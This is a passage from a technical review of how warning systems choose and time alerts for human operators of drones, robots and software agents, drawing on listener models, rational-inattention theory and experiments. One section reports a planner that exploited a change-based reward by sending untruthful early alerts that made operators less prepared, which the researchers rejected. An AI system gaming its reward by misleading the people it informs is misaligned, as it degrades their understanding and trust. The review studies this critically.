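The two possible errors also have different consequences. Suppose the planner assumes graded attention but the operator attends only to the most likely battery. When only drone 2's battery is low, the planner calculates that the alert "battery" raises the operator's belief to 0.36, but it actually stays at 0.20. The planner may then move on, leaving the problem unnoticed. If the planner instead assumes winner-take-all attention but the operator divides theirs among the batteries, it will calculate no benefit from the short alert and be more likely to name drone 2 in full. The longer alert takes more time to speak,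 which could delay a warning about something else.

Deriving attention directly from probability is questionable. An operator who thinks there is a 60% chance that the voice means drone 3 need not give drone 3 60% of their attention, because they could check all four batteries within a couple of seconds. The listener model also treats each alert as referring to exactly one property, so drones 3 and 2 compete for weight even when both batteries are low and "battery" is true of both.

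### Why averages cannot settle the question

In the random single choice model, an operator who hears "battery" checks just one battery. Each battery is chosen with probability proportional to its weight, so the operator doesn't always check the most likely one. The operator reads the chosen battery correctly and learns nothing about the others.

For any property, there is a probability a that the operator checks it and ends up with a belief of 1, and a probability 1 − a that they keep the old belief. The expected belief is

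a × 1 + (1 − a) × b_old,

which is exactly the graded formula. In the example, the operator checks drone 3 in 60% of cases, so the average belief about it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. For drone 2, the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The reward simply adds up beliefs, so its average is the same too, at 1.20.

An experiment that found average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.36 would count against strict winner-take-all attention, which predicts 1.00 and 0.20. But it could not show that anyone had shared their attention, because each person might have looked at only one battery.

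The evidence for Rational Speech Act models in general has the same weakness. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) compares such a model with data from an earlier online experiment in which people heard a description and picked the object they thought the speaker meant. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.98 with people's choices. But each person could pick only one object per trial, so the graded pattern describes the choices taken together, and we can't tell from it whether any individual had several objects in mind.

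To separate the two accounts, researchers need to know what one person took in on one occasion. Suppose graded attention means the operator takes in each reading independently, with a probability equal to its weight. Both accounts then give the operator a 60% chance of taking in drone 3's reading and a 20% chance of taking in drone 2's, but they differ in how often the operator takes in both.

| | Takes in both | Drone 3 only | Drone 2 only | Neither |
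|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, graded | 12% | 48% | 8% | 32% |
| Random single choice | 0% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Graded attention could also mean that the operator gets a blurred impression of every battery each time. Confidence ratings would then help distinguish this from random single choice. Blurred impressions should produce many middling ratings, while random single choice should produce near-certainty about one battery and no change for the rest.

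Timing matters just as much, because an operator who attends to one thing at a time can still check several things quickly. At 0.4 seconds per look, the figure Senders used for aircraft instruments, checking two batteries takes less than a second. In the 2026 experiment, Das and colleagues found that when an alert fitted two critical properties, people caught both 70% of the time, but they had seconds to do so. They also responded with a mouse, so they could click only one cell at a time. A proper test would show the readings too briefly for a second look and then ask about both. Response times alone may not be enough, because processing two readings together but slowly can produce the same delays as reading them in turn.

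### What a second alert changes

The averages match for only one step. Suppose drones 3 and 2 are both still low and the voice says "battery" again. The listener's prior now depends on the beliefs formed after the first alert, which differ between the two accounts.

The operator with graded attention always enters the second step with the same beliefs: 0.84, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives drone 2 a weight of 0.26, and the belief about it rises to 0.53. The operator who picks at random enters the second step in one of several states. In 60% of cases, they have just read drone 3's battery and are certain that it is low. This certainty makes them even more likely to read drone 3 again, which teaches them nothing new. On average, their belief about drone 2 reaches only 0.46.

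| How the operator attends | Drone 3 after one alert | Drone 2 after one alert | Drone 3 after two | Drone 2 after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Random single choice | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Random single choice, never the same battery twice | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Winner-take-all | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

*Average belief that each battery is low, when both are.*

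If the weights stayed fixed at 0.6 and 0.2, both accounts would leave the same average doubt after any number of alerts n, namely (1 − a)ⁿ × (1 − b_old). The averages differ because the weights depend on beliefs, and beliefs now depend on what the operator happened to read.

A small change to the operator's memory reverses the ranking. An operator who attends to one battery at a time but remembers which one they have just checked does better than one who shares attention (0.64 versus 0.53 for drone 2). In the bottom row, at the opposite extreme, the winner-take-all operator is certain about drone 3, so drone 3 remains the likeliest meaning of "battery" and takes all the attention again, however often the voice repeats the word. A real operator who had just clicked on drone 3 would presumably look elsewhere. Winner-take-all attention may therefore seem restrictive partly because the model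 keeps no record of the problems the operator has already dealt with.

When only drone 2's battery is low, the first alert sends the winner-take-all operator to drone 3, where they find nothing wrong. The second alert corrects this by sending them to drone 2, and they become certain its battery is low, whereas an operator with graded attention reaches only 0.66 confidence. Planning several alerts ahead therefore requires knowing the type of operator, even where choosing one alert at a time would not.

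### An argument from scarce capacity

An argument from the economic theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed in 2003, suggests that people who are short of capacity should concentrate on few things. The theory starts from the premise that people cannot process all the information available to them but can choose what to process and how precisely (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, *Rational Inattention*, 2021).

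The theory measures processing in bits. If an uncertain quantity follows a bell curve, each bit of processing devoted to it cuts its variance to a quarter, which halves the typical error. Suppose the operator is tracking the battery levels of drones 2 and 3, and the loss from uncertainty about each level is its variance multiplied by its importance. This importance-weighted variance is 4 for drone 3 and 1 for drone 2.

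The first bit reduces the loss far more on drone 3 (from 4 to 1) than on drone 2 (from 1 to 0.25). Once drone 3's loss falls to 1, the two batteries have equal losses, and the operator should divide any further capacity evenly between them. With 2 bits, drone 3 gets the whole first bit and half of the second, so the split is 1.5 to 0.5. With 1 bit or less, drone 3 gets everything.

Information theorists call this procedure reverse water-filling. If V is a quantity's importance-weighted variance and θ is a common level, then

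bits for each quantity = max(0, ½ log₂(V/θ)),

with θ set so that the bits add up to the capacity available. The operator brings every loss above θ down to θ and ignores everything below it.

| Capacity | Bits for drone 3 | Bits for drone 2 | Cut in variance, drone 3 | Cut in variance, drone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0% |
| 2 bits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 50% |
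| 4 bits | 2.5 | 1.5 | 97% | 87.5% |

Kőszegi and Matějka (2020) use the same method in *Choice Simplification* to explain how people simplify spending decisions. They find that when attention takes effort, a person ranks information in a "pecking order" and may ignore whatever comes last.

The capacity argument gives some support to the idea that a busy operator attends to one thing, but it differs from d-RSA's winner-take-all rule. In d-RSA, the winning property gets a weight of 1, so the operator learns it perfectly, and the weights for an alert add up to 1 however busy the operator is. In the capacity argument, an operator with half a bit of capacity ignores drone 2 and still has a poor grasp of drone 3. A realistic model of load would have to reduce the total weight as well as concentrate it.

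The two approaches can also favour different properties. The winner-take-all rule favours the property that the operator most strongly believes to be critical, while the capacity argument favours the one where there is most to learn, weighted by importance. Suppose the operator is 95% sure that drone 3's battery is low and 40% sure that drone 2's is. Under the winner-take-all rule, they attend to drone 3's battery, where they have little left to learn. Under the capacity argument, they attend to drone 2's if both batteries are equally important.

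The model predicts that scarce capacity concentrates attention most when one problem clearly outweighs the rest, and not at all when all problems matter equally. If two drones both have an importance-weighted variance of 1, the best split is even at any capacity. If the variances are 4 and 1, drone 2 gets no attention once capacity falls to 1 bit. If they are 16 and 1, it gets none once capacity falls to 2 bits.

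Whether a new problem takes attention from the old ones depends on which version of the theory holds. Sims originally assumed that people have a fixed capacity, but most later work assigns a cost to each bit and lets people process as much as they find worthwhile. With a fixed capacity of 2 bits, adding a third property with an importance-weighted variance of 16 reduces the attention given to drone 3's battery from 1.5 bits to 0.5, and to drone 2's from 0.5 to zero. With a fixed cost per bit, the operator would process more in total and give each battery as much attention as before. In a financial example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, trouble in one market can draw investors' attention away from a healthy one if their capacity is fixed. For alerts, the question is whether people can make an extra effort in an emergency, and for how long.

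### Whether the argument fits an operator

The calculation assumes that the quantities are independent, that people allocate their capacity optimally, and that load takes capacity away.

The critical properties are roughly independent in the 2025 simulations, where Das and colleagues drew them at random. They are less likely to be independent in a real fleet, because one gust can hit several drones. Suppose the wind speeds at two drones each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The most useful thing to learn is then the wind they have in common. If the operator could attend to it directly, one bit of information would cut the variance of both wind speeds by about two thirds. An observer might conclude that the operator was sharing attention between two properties, even though the operator was attending only to the common wind. A display of separate numbers doesn't show the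 common wind, but reading one drone's wind speed exactly would still remove 64% of the variance in the other's.

The value of information also depends on the decision being made. In Kőszegi and Matějka's simplest example, a shopper chooses how much to buy of two goods and can find out only one thing about their own tastes. If the goods are substitutes, the shopper does best to find out which one they prefer. If the goods go together, the shopper does better to find out how much they want of both in total. By the same logic, an operator with one free landing pad needs to know which of two batteries is lower, and cannot learn this from either reading alone. A rule that gives all attention to one property cannot represent that comparison.

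Of the model's assumptions, optimal allocation of attention is the weakest for alerts. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for decisions that people make repeatedly and with plenty of information, since they can learn over time what deserves attention. In support of the theory, Brazilian inflation forecasters updated their forecasts more often, and more accurately, on the day of a monthly contest. But forecasters can plan for a contest, whereas a rotor failure is more like the car in front bursting a tyre and spinning out of control. Maćkowiak and colleagues doubt that a driver in that situation would instantly pick out the most useful information. The eye-tracking studies described earlier also cast doubt on optimal allocation, since a dial's position and movement drew people's eyes whether or not the dial mattered.

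Laboratory results also raise doubts about bits as a measure of effort. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, although the standard measure predicts equal errors everywhere. If operators behave the same way, they will miss unexpected problems more often than the theory predicts. In another experiment, people found it harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than to tell 10 from 90, which the measure also fails to predict. This second result matters less for the drone display than it would for a panel of dials, because the display's numbers are written out and 14% is as easy to read as 90%.

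Load may not simply reduce capacity either. In experiments by Lavie and co-workers, perceptual load reduced distraction, as the capacity argument predicts, but memory load increased it. An operator who is memorising figures for a colleague may therefore spread their attention over whatever is conspicuous instead of narrowing it to the most important property.

The idea that load makes attention winner-take-all appears in the 2025 appendix only as an example for future work ("high load→ binary"). Das and colleagues did not simulate operators under different loads. Their 2026 experiment used the same graded planner and varied what people knew beforehand, not how busy they were. Switching a planner to winner-take-all attention whenever it detects high load would therefore be a guess. The switch would make the planner more likely to spell out unexpected problems, which would take up speaking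 time when there are several problems to report. It would also raise the planner's estimate of how well short alerts about expected problems work, and that estimate would be too high if a busy operator had forgotten what to expect.

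## Choosing and timing alerts: calculations and simulated operators

A listener model predicts how one alert changes what an operator believes. A warning system also needs a rule for deciding whether an alert is worth the interruption and which alert to give first. Researchers have proposed such rules since the 1990s and have tested most of them by calculation or on simulated operators, which lets them compare a rule's choice with the best one available.

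### Weighing delay against interruption

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a 1999 conference paper that went online in 2013, gives the basic rule that a system should send an alert when the expected loss from the person finding out late is greater than the expected loss from interrupting them.

Horvitz and colleagues designed their program for office workers and their email. It estimates what a person is doing from their calendar, the time of day, the sounds in the room, the application they have open and their use of the keyboard and mouse. It assigns a probability to each of a dozen activities, such as focused writing, a meeting or casual conversation. This distribution differs in kind from those in the eye-tracking models. The person is doing only one of these things, so a probability of 30% measures the program's uncertainty, not a share of the person's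 attention.

Let p(F) be the probability of activity F and C(F) the cost of interrupting it. Let p(H) be the probability that the problem has urgency H, and R(H) the loss per second of delay at that urgency. If the person would otherwise discover the problem after an expected D seconds, the alert is worth sending when

D × Σ p(H) R(H) > Σ p(F) C(F).

Suppose a system detects an odd reading on drone 3. There is a 30% chance of a serious fault, which causes a loss of 1 unit per second of delay, and a 70% chance of a minor one, which causes a loss of 0.05 units per second. The expected loss is 0.335 units per second. The operator would look at that reading unprompted in about 10 seconds, so an immediate alert avoids an expected loss of about 3.35 units.

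There is a 70% chance that the operator is scanning the display, where an interruption causes a loss of 1 unit, a 20% chance that they are dealing with another problem (10 units), and a 10% chance that they are talking to a colleague (3 units). The expected loss from interrupting is 3.0 units, so the alert is barely worth sending. If the chance of scanning were 50% and the chance of dealing with another problem were 40%, the expected loss would rise to 4.8 units and the system should not send the alert. It also should not send the alert if the operator would look within 4 seconds anyway, because the alert would then prevent a loss of only 1.34 units.

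An alert can pass this test and still be better delayed. In the example, alerting now has a net value of 0.35. If the operator is certain to be back to scanning in two seconds, waiting loses 0.67 units but reduces the penalty for interrupting from 3.0 to 1.0, for a net value of 1.68. The rule compares alerting now with not alerting at all, so a system that uses it also needs a forecast of when the operator will be free.

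Grouping messages can also help. If two messages are worth 2 units each and an interruption does 3 units of harm, neither message justifies an alert on its own. A combined alert is justified if it does less than 4 units of harm. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values overstates the benefit when messages overlap, as several emails about one meeting would.

They put part of this into a program called Priorities, which estimates an email's urgency from its sender, recipients and wording. One of the researchers scored 200 emails by hand, and the scores correlated at 0.9 with the program's estimates. That is good evidence that software can learn one person's sense of urgency, although the person was one of its designers. The comparison did not test the other side of the rule, which is how disruptive an interruption would be. Many people at Microsoft received a version that rated urgency,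 but the version that weighed interruptions was still a test bed and used an attention model the researchers had built by hand.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar comparison to language-model agents that can either ask the user a question or act on their best guess. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its decision and asks only when the gain exceeds a fixed penalty per question. Suppose an answer would raise the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 70%. The gain is 1 point for a medical diagnosis worth 10 points, but only 0.1 for an animal-guessing game worth 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent would ask only about the diagnosis. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the penalty is the same whether the user is idle or busy, so the rule leaves out the inference about attention that was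 central to the 1999 paper.

### Planning seven steps ahead

Judging alerts one at a time can lead to poor choices when problems arrive together. The d-RSA planner, which contains the listener model from the previous section, compares whole sequences of alerts instead.

The planner considers every sequence of alerts that fits into seven time steps. Until a long alert ends, no other alert can start and the simulated operator pays no new attention to anything. For each sequence, the planner adds up the listener model's reward (the operator's belief in the true values of the critical properties) over all seven steps. It then picks the sequence with the highest total.

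With a vocabulary of 24 full alerts of three steps each, six short ones of two steps, and a beep and a silence of one step each, 20,768 sequences fill the seven steps exactly, and about 790 million fill 14 steps. Das and colleagues gave each computing job at least 30 processor cores and 640 gigabytes of memory. For real use, they suggest sampling promising sequences instead of listing them all.

The calculation favors long alerts in one respect, because the simulated operator's belief changes in the step when an alert begins, and the remaining steps only delay whatever comes next. A real operator who hears "drone 3, battery low" has to wait for the end of the phrase, or at least for the word "battery", to know which number to check.

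Das and colleagues compared four versions of the program in 800 simulated scenes to find out what planning and knowledge of the user each contribute. The simplest version picks the best single alert whenever the channel is free and treats all users alike. The second adds planning, the third instead takes the user's beliefs into account, and the full version does both. Each scene had two to four critical properties, which began together or up to three steps apart. The simulated users started with a 10%, 25%, 50% or 80% chance of holding correct beliefs about these properties.

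The full version earned more reward than each of the others. Its advantage was largest when there were many problems or when they came close together, and planning helped more when the program also had the user's beliefs. Those beliefs were most useful when the user already knew a lot, because the program could then use short alerts. (When Das and colleagues later tested the planner on people, the largest benefit went to those who knew least.)

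The full version predictably scored highest. It searches every permitted sequence for the highest reward, and the reward comes from a simulated user whose beliefs and reactions it models exactly, so no other version could score higher with that user. The simulation can measure how much reward the simpler versions lose and in which scenes.

The results on timing are more informative, because the program did not optimise timing directly. The full version was the quickest to raise problems that the user did not expect, and the only one to raise them significantly sooner than expected problems. The version with user beliefs but no planning showed no significant preference, but it did not differ significantly from the full version either (p = 0.12). The evidence that this prioritising requires planning is therefore weak.

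### Two scenes in detail

In the first scene below (A in the 2025 paper), the user already expects the first two problems. In the second (C), the user has a better idea of the battery and altitude problems than of the rotor failure. An arrow means the previous alert is still playing.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
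| **Scene A: problem begins** | | Drone 2 distance | Drone 3 altitude | Drone 3 distance | Drone 4 no-fly zone | | | |
| Simplest version | silence | "drone 2, distance" | → | → | "drone 3, altitude" | → | → | 9.65 |
| Full version | silence | beep | "altitude" | → | "drone 3, distance" | → | → | 12.29 |
| **Scene C: problem begins** | Drone 1 battery | Drone 2 rotor | Drone 2 altitude | Drone 2 no-fly zone | | | | |
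| Simplest version | "drone 1, battery" | → | → | "drone 2, altitude" | → | → | beep | 13.74 |
| Full version | "battery" | → | "drone 2, rotor" | → | → | "altitude" | → | 19.08 |

In scene A, the simplest version takes six steps to describe two problems that the user expects. The full version covers both in three steps, using a beep and a single word, which leaves time to describe drone 3's distance in full. In scene C, the full version spends one fewer step on the battery and uses the time to name the failed rotor, which the simplest version leaves out.

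If every problem lasts until the end of the scene, a perfectly informed user would earn the maximum of 18 points in scene A and 22 in scene C. The full version raises the score from 54% to 68% of the maximum in scene A and from 62% to 87% in scene C.

Neither version includes the no-fly zone in either scene. The reward weights every critical property equally, so a drone in forbidden airspace counts no more than one too far from its destination. Das and colleagues leave degrees of urgency to future work. An operator would probably want the program to account for urgency before relying on it to decide which problems to leave out.

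### Rewards that encouraged the wrong alerts

Das and colleagues also tried rewarding changes in belief, which seems closer to the purpose of an alert. In 12 trial scenes, the planner exploited this reward by alerting the user to properties that were close to the danger range but not yet in it, which led to larger changes in belief later.

The formula shows how that can happen. Suppose drone 3's battery is at 17% and about to fall to 14%, which is critical, and the operator gives 14% a probability of 0.3. If the planner waits for the fall and then sends a full alert, the operator's belief in 14% rises from 0.3 to 1, for a reward of 0.7. If the planner also sends an alert before the fall, the operator reads 17% and their belief in 14% drops to 0. The second alert then raises it from 0 to 1, for a reward of 1. The planner gets a larger reward by first making the operator less prepared. The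 final reward is based on the level of belief at each step, so both routes end at 1 and the early alert gains nothing from the larger jump.

Another candidate gave credit for correct beliefs about non-critical properties. With a small credit, the planner favoured beeps, because a beep spreads a little attention over everything. A larger credit fixed this but did no better than ignoring those properties.

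Early alerts still occur with the final reward. In a scene where four problems begin together at step 3, the full version announces "drone 4, altitude" at step 1 and earns 11.24 points, against 5.29 for the simplest version. Das and colleagues present this as useful anticipation, although they rejected the change-based reward because its early alerts were untruthful and could undermine trust. An operator who checks drone 4 and finds a normal altitude can't tell useful anticipation from an untruthful alert. The simulated user's trust never falls, so the calculation can't show whether warning early is worth a false alarm.

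Early alerts also depend on the planner having every reading for all seven steps in advance, and it starts with the user's exact beliefs. Some problems, such as a steadily draining battery, give warning, but a rotor failure usually doesn't. If a second problem has only a one in ten chance of arriving, the time a short alert saves for it is worth about a tenth of what the planner calculates. A real system would also have to estimate what the operator knows, and a wrong estimate makes short alerts riskier.

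### Learning from simulated looks

Klößner and colleagues avoid listing sequences by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their program decides which of 32 properties (eight for each of four drones) to highlight on a screen.

At each step, the simulation updates the readings and the highlights. A gaze model, which the researchers had fitted to data from people watching a similar display, then gives the probability that the operator looks at each property next. The simulation draws one property at random from those probabilities, and the operator learns its true value. The operator's other beliefs don't change. This is the random single choice from the previous section, with gaze probabilities in place of a listener's interpretation.

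The program loses points for every difference between the readings and the operator's beliefs, weighted by importance. For example, it loses 100 points for each step in which the operator is wrong about whether a rotor is working. It also loses a fixed 500 points for each step in which it highlights a reading. This is more than the highlight can save in one step, so highlighting improves the score only if it prevents a longer period of ignorance.

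In a simplified calculation, suppose a rotor fails and the operator has a 2% chance per step of looking at it unprompted. They take 50 steps on average to notice, for a penalty of about 4,900 points. A highlight that raises the chance to 30% cuts the average to 3.3 steps and the total penalty to about 1,900 points, so it is worthwhile. But if the operator already had a 20% chance of looking at the rotor, the penalty without a highlight would be only about 400 points. The program's decision therefore depends heavily on how well the gaze model predicts where people look without help.

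Klößner and colleagues report only qualitative results, with no scores to show how often the program beats a fixed rule. The program often highlighted serious problems or large gaps in the operator's knowledge, but it sometimes failed to highlight a problem when doing so would probably have helped. In their example, drone 3 is in dangerously strong wind and its rotor has just started working again. The program highlights the recovered rotor. The simulated operator happens to look at the wind speed first, then at the rotor, and the program removes the highlight. A fixed rule would have highlighted the wind, which the operator had already seen. The program's choice makes sense because the reward penalizes ignorance of good news as much as ignorance of bad news, but many operators would find it odd.

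Another learned policy has been tested in simulation and then with people. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a program to decide when an exploring robot should call its operator. The program predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after the operator steps in, but it does not model attention. Its simulated users always respond immediately, though the quality of their help varies. In the simulation, with novice users, the robot explored 14% more area under the learned policy than under a fixed rule that called for help whenever the robot was stuck or making no progress.

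Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot while also checking the objects it had detected. They covered 678 square metres in ten minutes with the learned alerts, 596 with the fixed rule and 569 with no alerts. The gain over the fixed rule was again 14%, with 10.7 alerts per session instead of 17. Workload ratings fell from 43.8 to 39.5 on the NASA-TLX. The simulation predicted recovery time, the time from an alert until the robot resumed useful exploration, much less accurately. Recovery time fell from 101 to 41 seconds for simulated novices but only from 14 to 11 seconds for real people, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

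This is the most encouraging result for rules derived from simulation, though most of the participants were novices and each supervised only one robot. It also suggests a system can choose better moments to interrupt without modelling the operator's attention, as long as it has good estimates of when help is useful.

### Several agents and one person

An operator who supervises several software agents receives questions as well as warnings, and can't answer all the questions at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for it or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the operator a question, and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. The operator has a fixed probability of being available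 in each period, and answers one question when available. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, questions and answers.

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone can always rank questions optimally. In their example, the operator is always available, the agents have no other work, and a single search settles whether the records contain the answer. Each search carries a penalty of 0.01, and asking and answering a question carry a combined penalty of 0.10.

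| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only tasks A and B, the first period's penalty is 5.11 whichever question the operator answers, because both tasks are unfinished and the agent whose question goes unanswered searches. If the operator answers A, B's search has a 90% chance of failing and adding another 1.10, for an expected total of 6.10. If the operator answers B, A's search has a 25% chance of failing and adding another 4.10, for an expected total of 6.135, so the operator should answer A first.

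Adding task C raises the loss in the first period to 5.61. If the operator answers A, B and C will probably both be left waiting, and the expected total loss is 7.65. If the operator answers B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving only C waiting, and the expected total is 7.36. The operator should now answer B before A, although neither task has changed, so a score that depends only on the task itself can't give the right order both with and without C.

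Wang and colleagues also found that an agent should sometimes ask sooner if it has other work to do, because it can do that work while waiting for the operator's reply, whereas a search would delay the work. In one example, the chance that the operator has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one unit of work left. Asking more questions therefore does not necessarily make worse use of the operator's attention.

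Finding the best plan directly becomes impractical with more than a few tasks, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each one. The pairwise policy that Wang and colleagues propose solves only small problems exactly. It calculates the lowest expected cost of each task with an operator to itself, and of each pair of tasks that share an operator. The price of sharing is then

price of a pair = cost of the pair when sharing − cost of each task alone.

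The policy estimates the future cost of a set of tasks by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the costs of all pairs of tasks. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

For example, suppose three agents can only wait for an answer, and their delays carry penalties of 4, 2 and 1 per period. The operator is available half of the time, so each answer takes two periods on average. In each pair, the less urgent task waits two extra periods, which gives penalties of 4, 2 and 2, or 8 in total. Calculating the delays directly gives the same total, because the second task waits two extra periods at a penalty of 2 each and the third waits four at a penalty of 1 each. The pairwise sum is exact here but only approximate when searches might still succeed.

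In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was at most 1.87% above it. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than that of asking in random order, and 29% lower than that of searching once before asking.

Most of these savings come from each agent sensibly weighing searching against asking, not from coordination. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that makes the same calculation for each task but ignores the competition for the operator. Its cost was within 1.24% of the optimum on average, and the pairwise policy's was only 1.1% lower, so coordination adds little with a handful of agents. It becomes more valuable as the number grows, and with 48 tasks the pairwise policy saved 12%. Coordination also prevents some large errors, since the policy without it was 21% above the optimum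 in its worst small case.

The policy needs an estimate of how often the operator is available. When the estimate was too low by 0.2, the average cost rose to 0.74% above the optimum, and in one case to 10%. Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with language-model agents that chose suppliers. The agents made no mistakes in 640 purchases, but the operator in that test was a script that always gave the correct answer.

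### When people had to follow the computed order

The pairwise policy also decides which question the operator answers. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) had tried something similar with people in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, but the benefit their model predicted did not appear.

In a simulated search mission, an operator has eight minutes to send robots into a building, collect objects and get every robot out. The score is the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. In a first study with 16 people, scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight robots, most people sent too many into the building and could not get them all out in time.

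From these data, Crandall and colleagues built a simulation of how robots progress with and without attention and how long people take to switch between them. They then looked for the best order of priorities for each of the eight minutes, such as putting robots that need a destination ahead of robots that are ready to pick something up. With 24 possible orders per minute, there are about 110 billion combinations, so they used a search method that repeatedly varies and recombines good candidates. According to the simulation, operators with eight robots would score almost three points more if they followed the resulting priorities.

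Twelve new participants tried three versions of the controls. In one they chose robots themselves, in another they chose with the computer's recommendations highlighted, and in the third they pressed a button and got whichever robot the computer selected. Scores didn't differ significantly, but the average was lowest when the computer selected the robot. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the number of objects they collected was clearly below the prediction.

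One reason was that people spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot the computer chose than people in the first study had spent on each robot. People who are given a robot have to find out why it needs help, which people who pick one usually know already. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions fitted the results. They had already corrected the simulation for a computer upgrade that made the mouse wheel more sensitive and shortened one task from 20 seconds to 15.

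Participants rated their workload lowest when the computer chose, but eight of the 12 liked that version least, and eight preferred recommendations. When participants received recommendations, their choices matched the computer's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% without guidance. Some said a highlight had drawn their attention to a robot they would have missed. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators but leave the decision to them. Participants in the robot study by Jiang and colleagues were free to ignore alerts, which fits that advice, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this freedom explains their different results.

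### Operators who adapt to their alerts

As the extra 1.6 seconds show, all these rules assume that people will go on attending, checking and responding as they did before the system began to choose for them. In the 1999 rule, the value of an alert depends on how soon the operator would have looked without it. But operators who trust their alerts may look less often. Participants in the study by Jiang and colleagues said that alerts reduced their need to keep monitoring the robot.

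If the operator in the first example starts checking drone 3 every 20 seconds instead of every 10, the same alert is worth 6.70 units instead of 3.35. The rule would then send more alerts, which could make the operator check even less often. Any problem the system misses would also go unnoticed for twice as long. None of these studies followed operators for long enough to see whether alerts reduce their checking in this way.

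The penalty for interrupting an operator is also largely a guess. Klößner and colleagues set it at 500 points per highlight, Wang and colleagues use a fixed penalty per question, and the d-RSA planner counts only the time an alert takes to speak. None of the three based the penalty on what people lost when they were interrupted, though it largely determines how many alerts a system sends. The penalty also stays the same after a series of useless alerts, when a real operator might have started to ignore them.

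## Laboratory experiments: one thing at a time or several at once

The simulated operators described so far divide their attention as their designers programmed them to. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people divide theirs, mostly with letters, coloured shapes and tones that last a fraction of a second. Their results fit neither of the two rules a listener model can use. People can take in several things at once, but they mostly choose their responses one at a time, and load does not reliably narrow their attention to a single item.

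### Two targets within half a second

People who have just spotted one target often miss another that follows closely, an effect called the attentional blink. *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function* describes a typical experiment. Characters appear one after another in the same place, each for about a tenth of a second. Most are digits, but two are letters, which the viewer has to remember. People usually get the first letter right more than 85% of the time, but they can miss the second as much as 60% more often than the first. The deficit is largest when the second letter comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the first, and it fades by about 500 milliseconds. Eye movements can't explain the deficit, because everything appears in one spot.

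According to *Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, the blink disappears when people only have to identify the second target, so merely seeing the first does not cause it. A common explanation, which *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* adopts, is that people process items in two stages. The first stage registers the features of everything in parallel. The second stores items in memory, but it has little capacity and is still processing the first target when the second arrives. While the second target waits, the next characters in the stream can overwrite it. *Blinded by the load* reports that the blink gets worse when the first target is harder to process, as this account would predict.

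The limit may not be fixed. Some people show no attentional blink, and *An Individual Differences Approach to Temporal Integration and Order Reversals* describes a rival view that people who do show one are using a poor strategy, particularly in how much attention they give the first target.

These results suggest a gap of at least half a second between two brief visual alerts that an operator must identify. The blink matters less for alerts that stay on the screen, because nothing overwrites them. It is also unlikely to affect successive messages from a single voice, since even a short spoken alert lasts longer than the blink. The main risk comes from uncoordinated systems, such as two panels that flash a third of a second apart.

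### The second response waits

Even when people notice both signals, they can be late in responding to the second. This delay is called the psychological refractory period, and research on it goes back to Telford's experiments in 1931. In a modern version, a person presses one key for a low tone and another for a high tone, and also responds to a second signal. The sooner the second signal follows the first, the slower the second response becomes, while the first hardly changes. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* puts the delay at half a second or more, which would add about 7 metres to the braking distance of a car at 30 miles per hour.

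The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* summarises the evidence that perception and movement mostly run in parallel, whereas people choose responses one after another. If both signals take equally long to perceive, then

wait = max(0, time to choose the first response − gap between the signals).

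Suppose the first choice takes 300 milliseconds. A second signal that arrives 100 milliseconds after the first has to wait 200 milliseconds, and one that arrives after 300 milliseconds doesn't have to wait.

Under this formula, the safe interval between alerts depends on how long the first decision takes. If an operator needs three seconds to decide what to do about drone 1's altitude, an alert that arrives one second into that decision has to wait two more. When two equally urgent alerts arrive together, the one that needs the shorter decision should go first. If one decision takes half a second and the other takes three seconds, starting with the shorter one delays the other alert by half a second instead of three. Decisions of several seconds are well outside the range of these experiments, though, and simulator studies with closely spaced alarms are a more direct test.

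The blink can destroy information, whereas the refractory period only postpones a response, though the operator may forget a spoken alert in the meantime.

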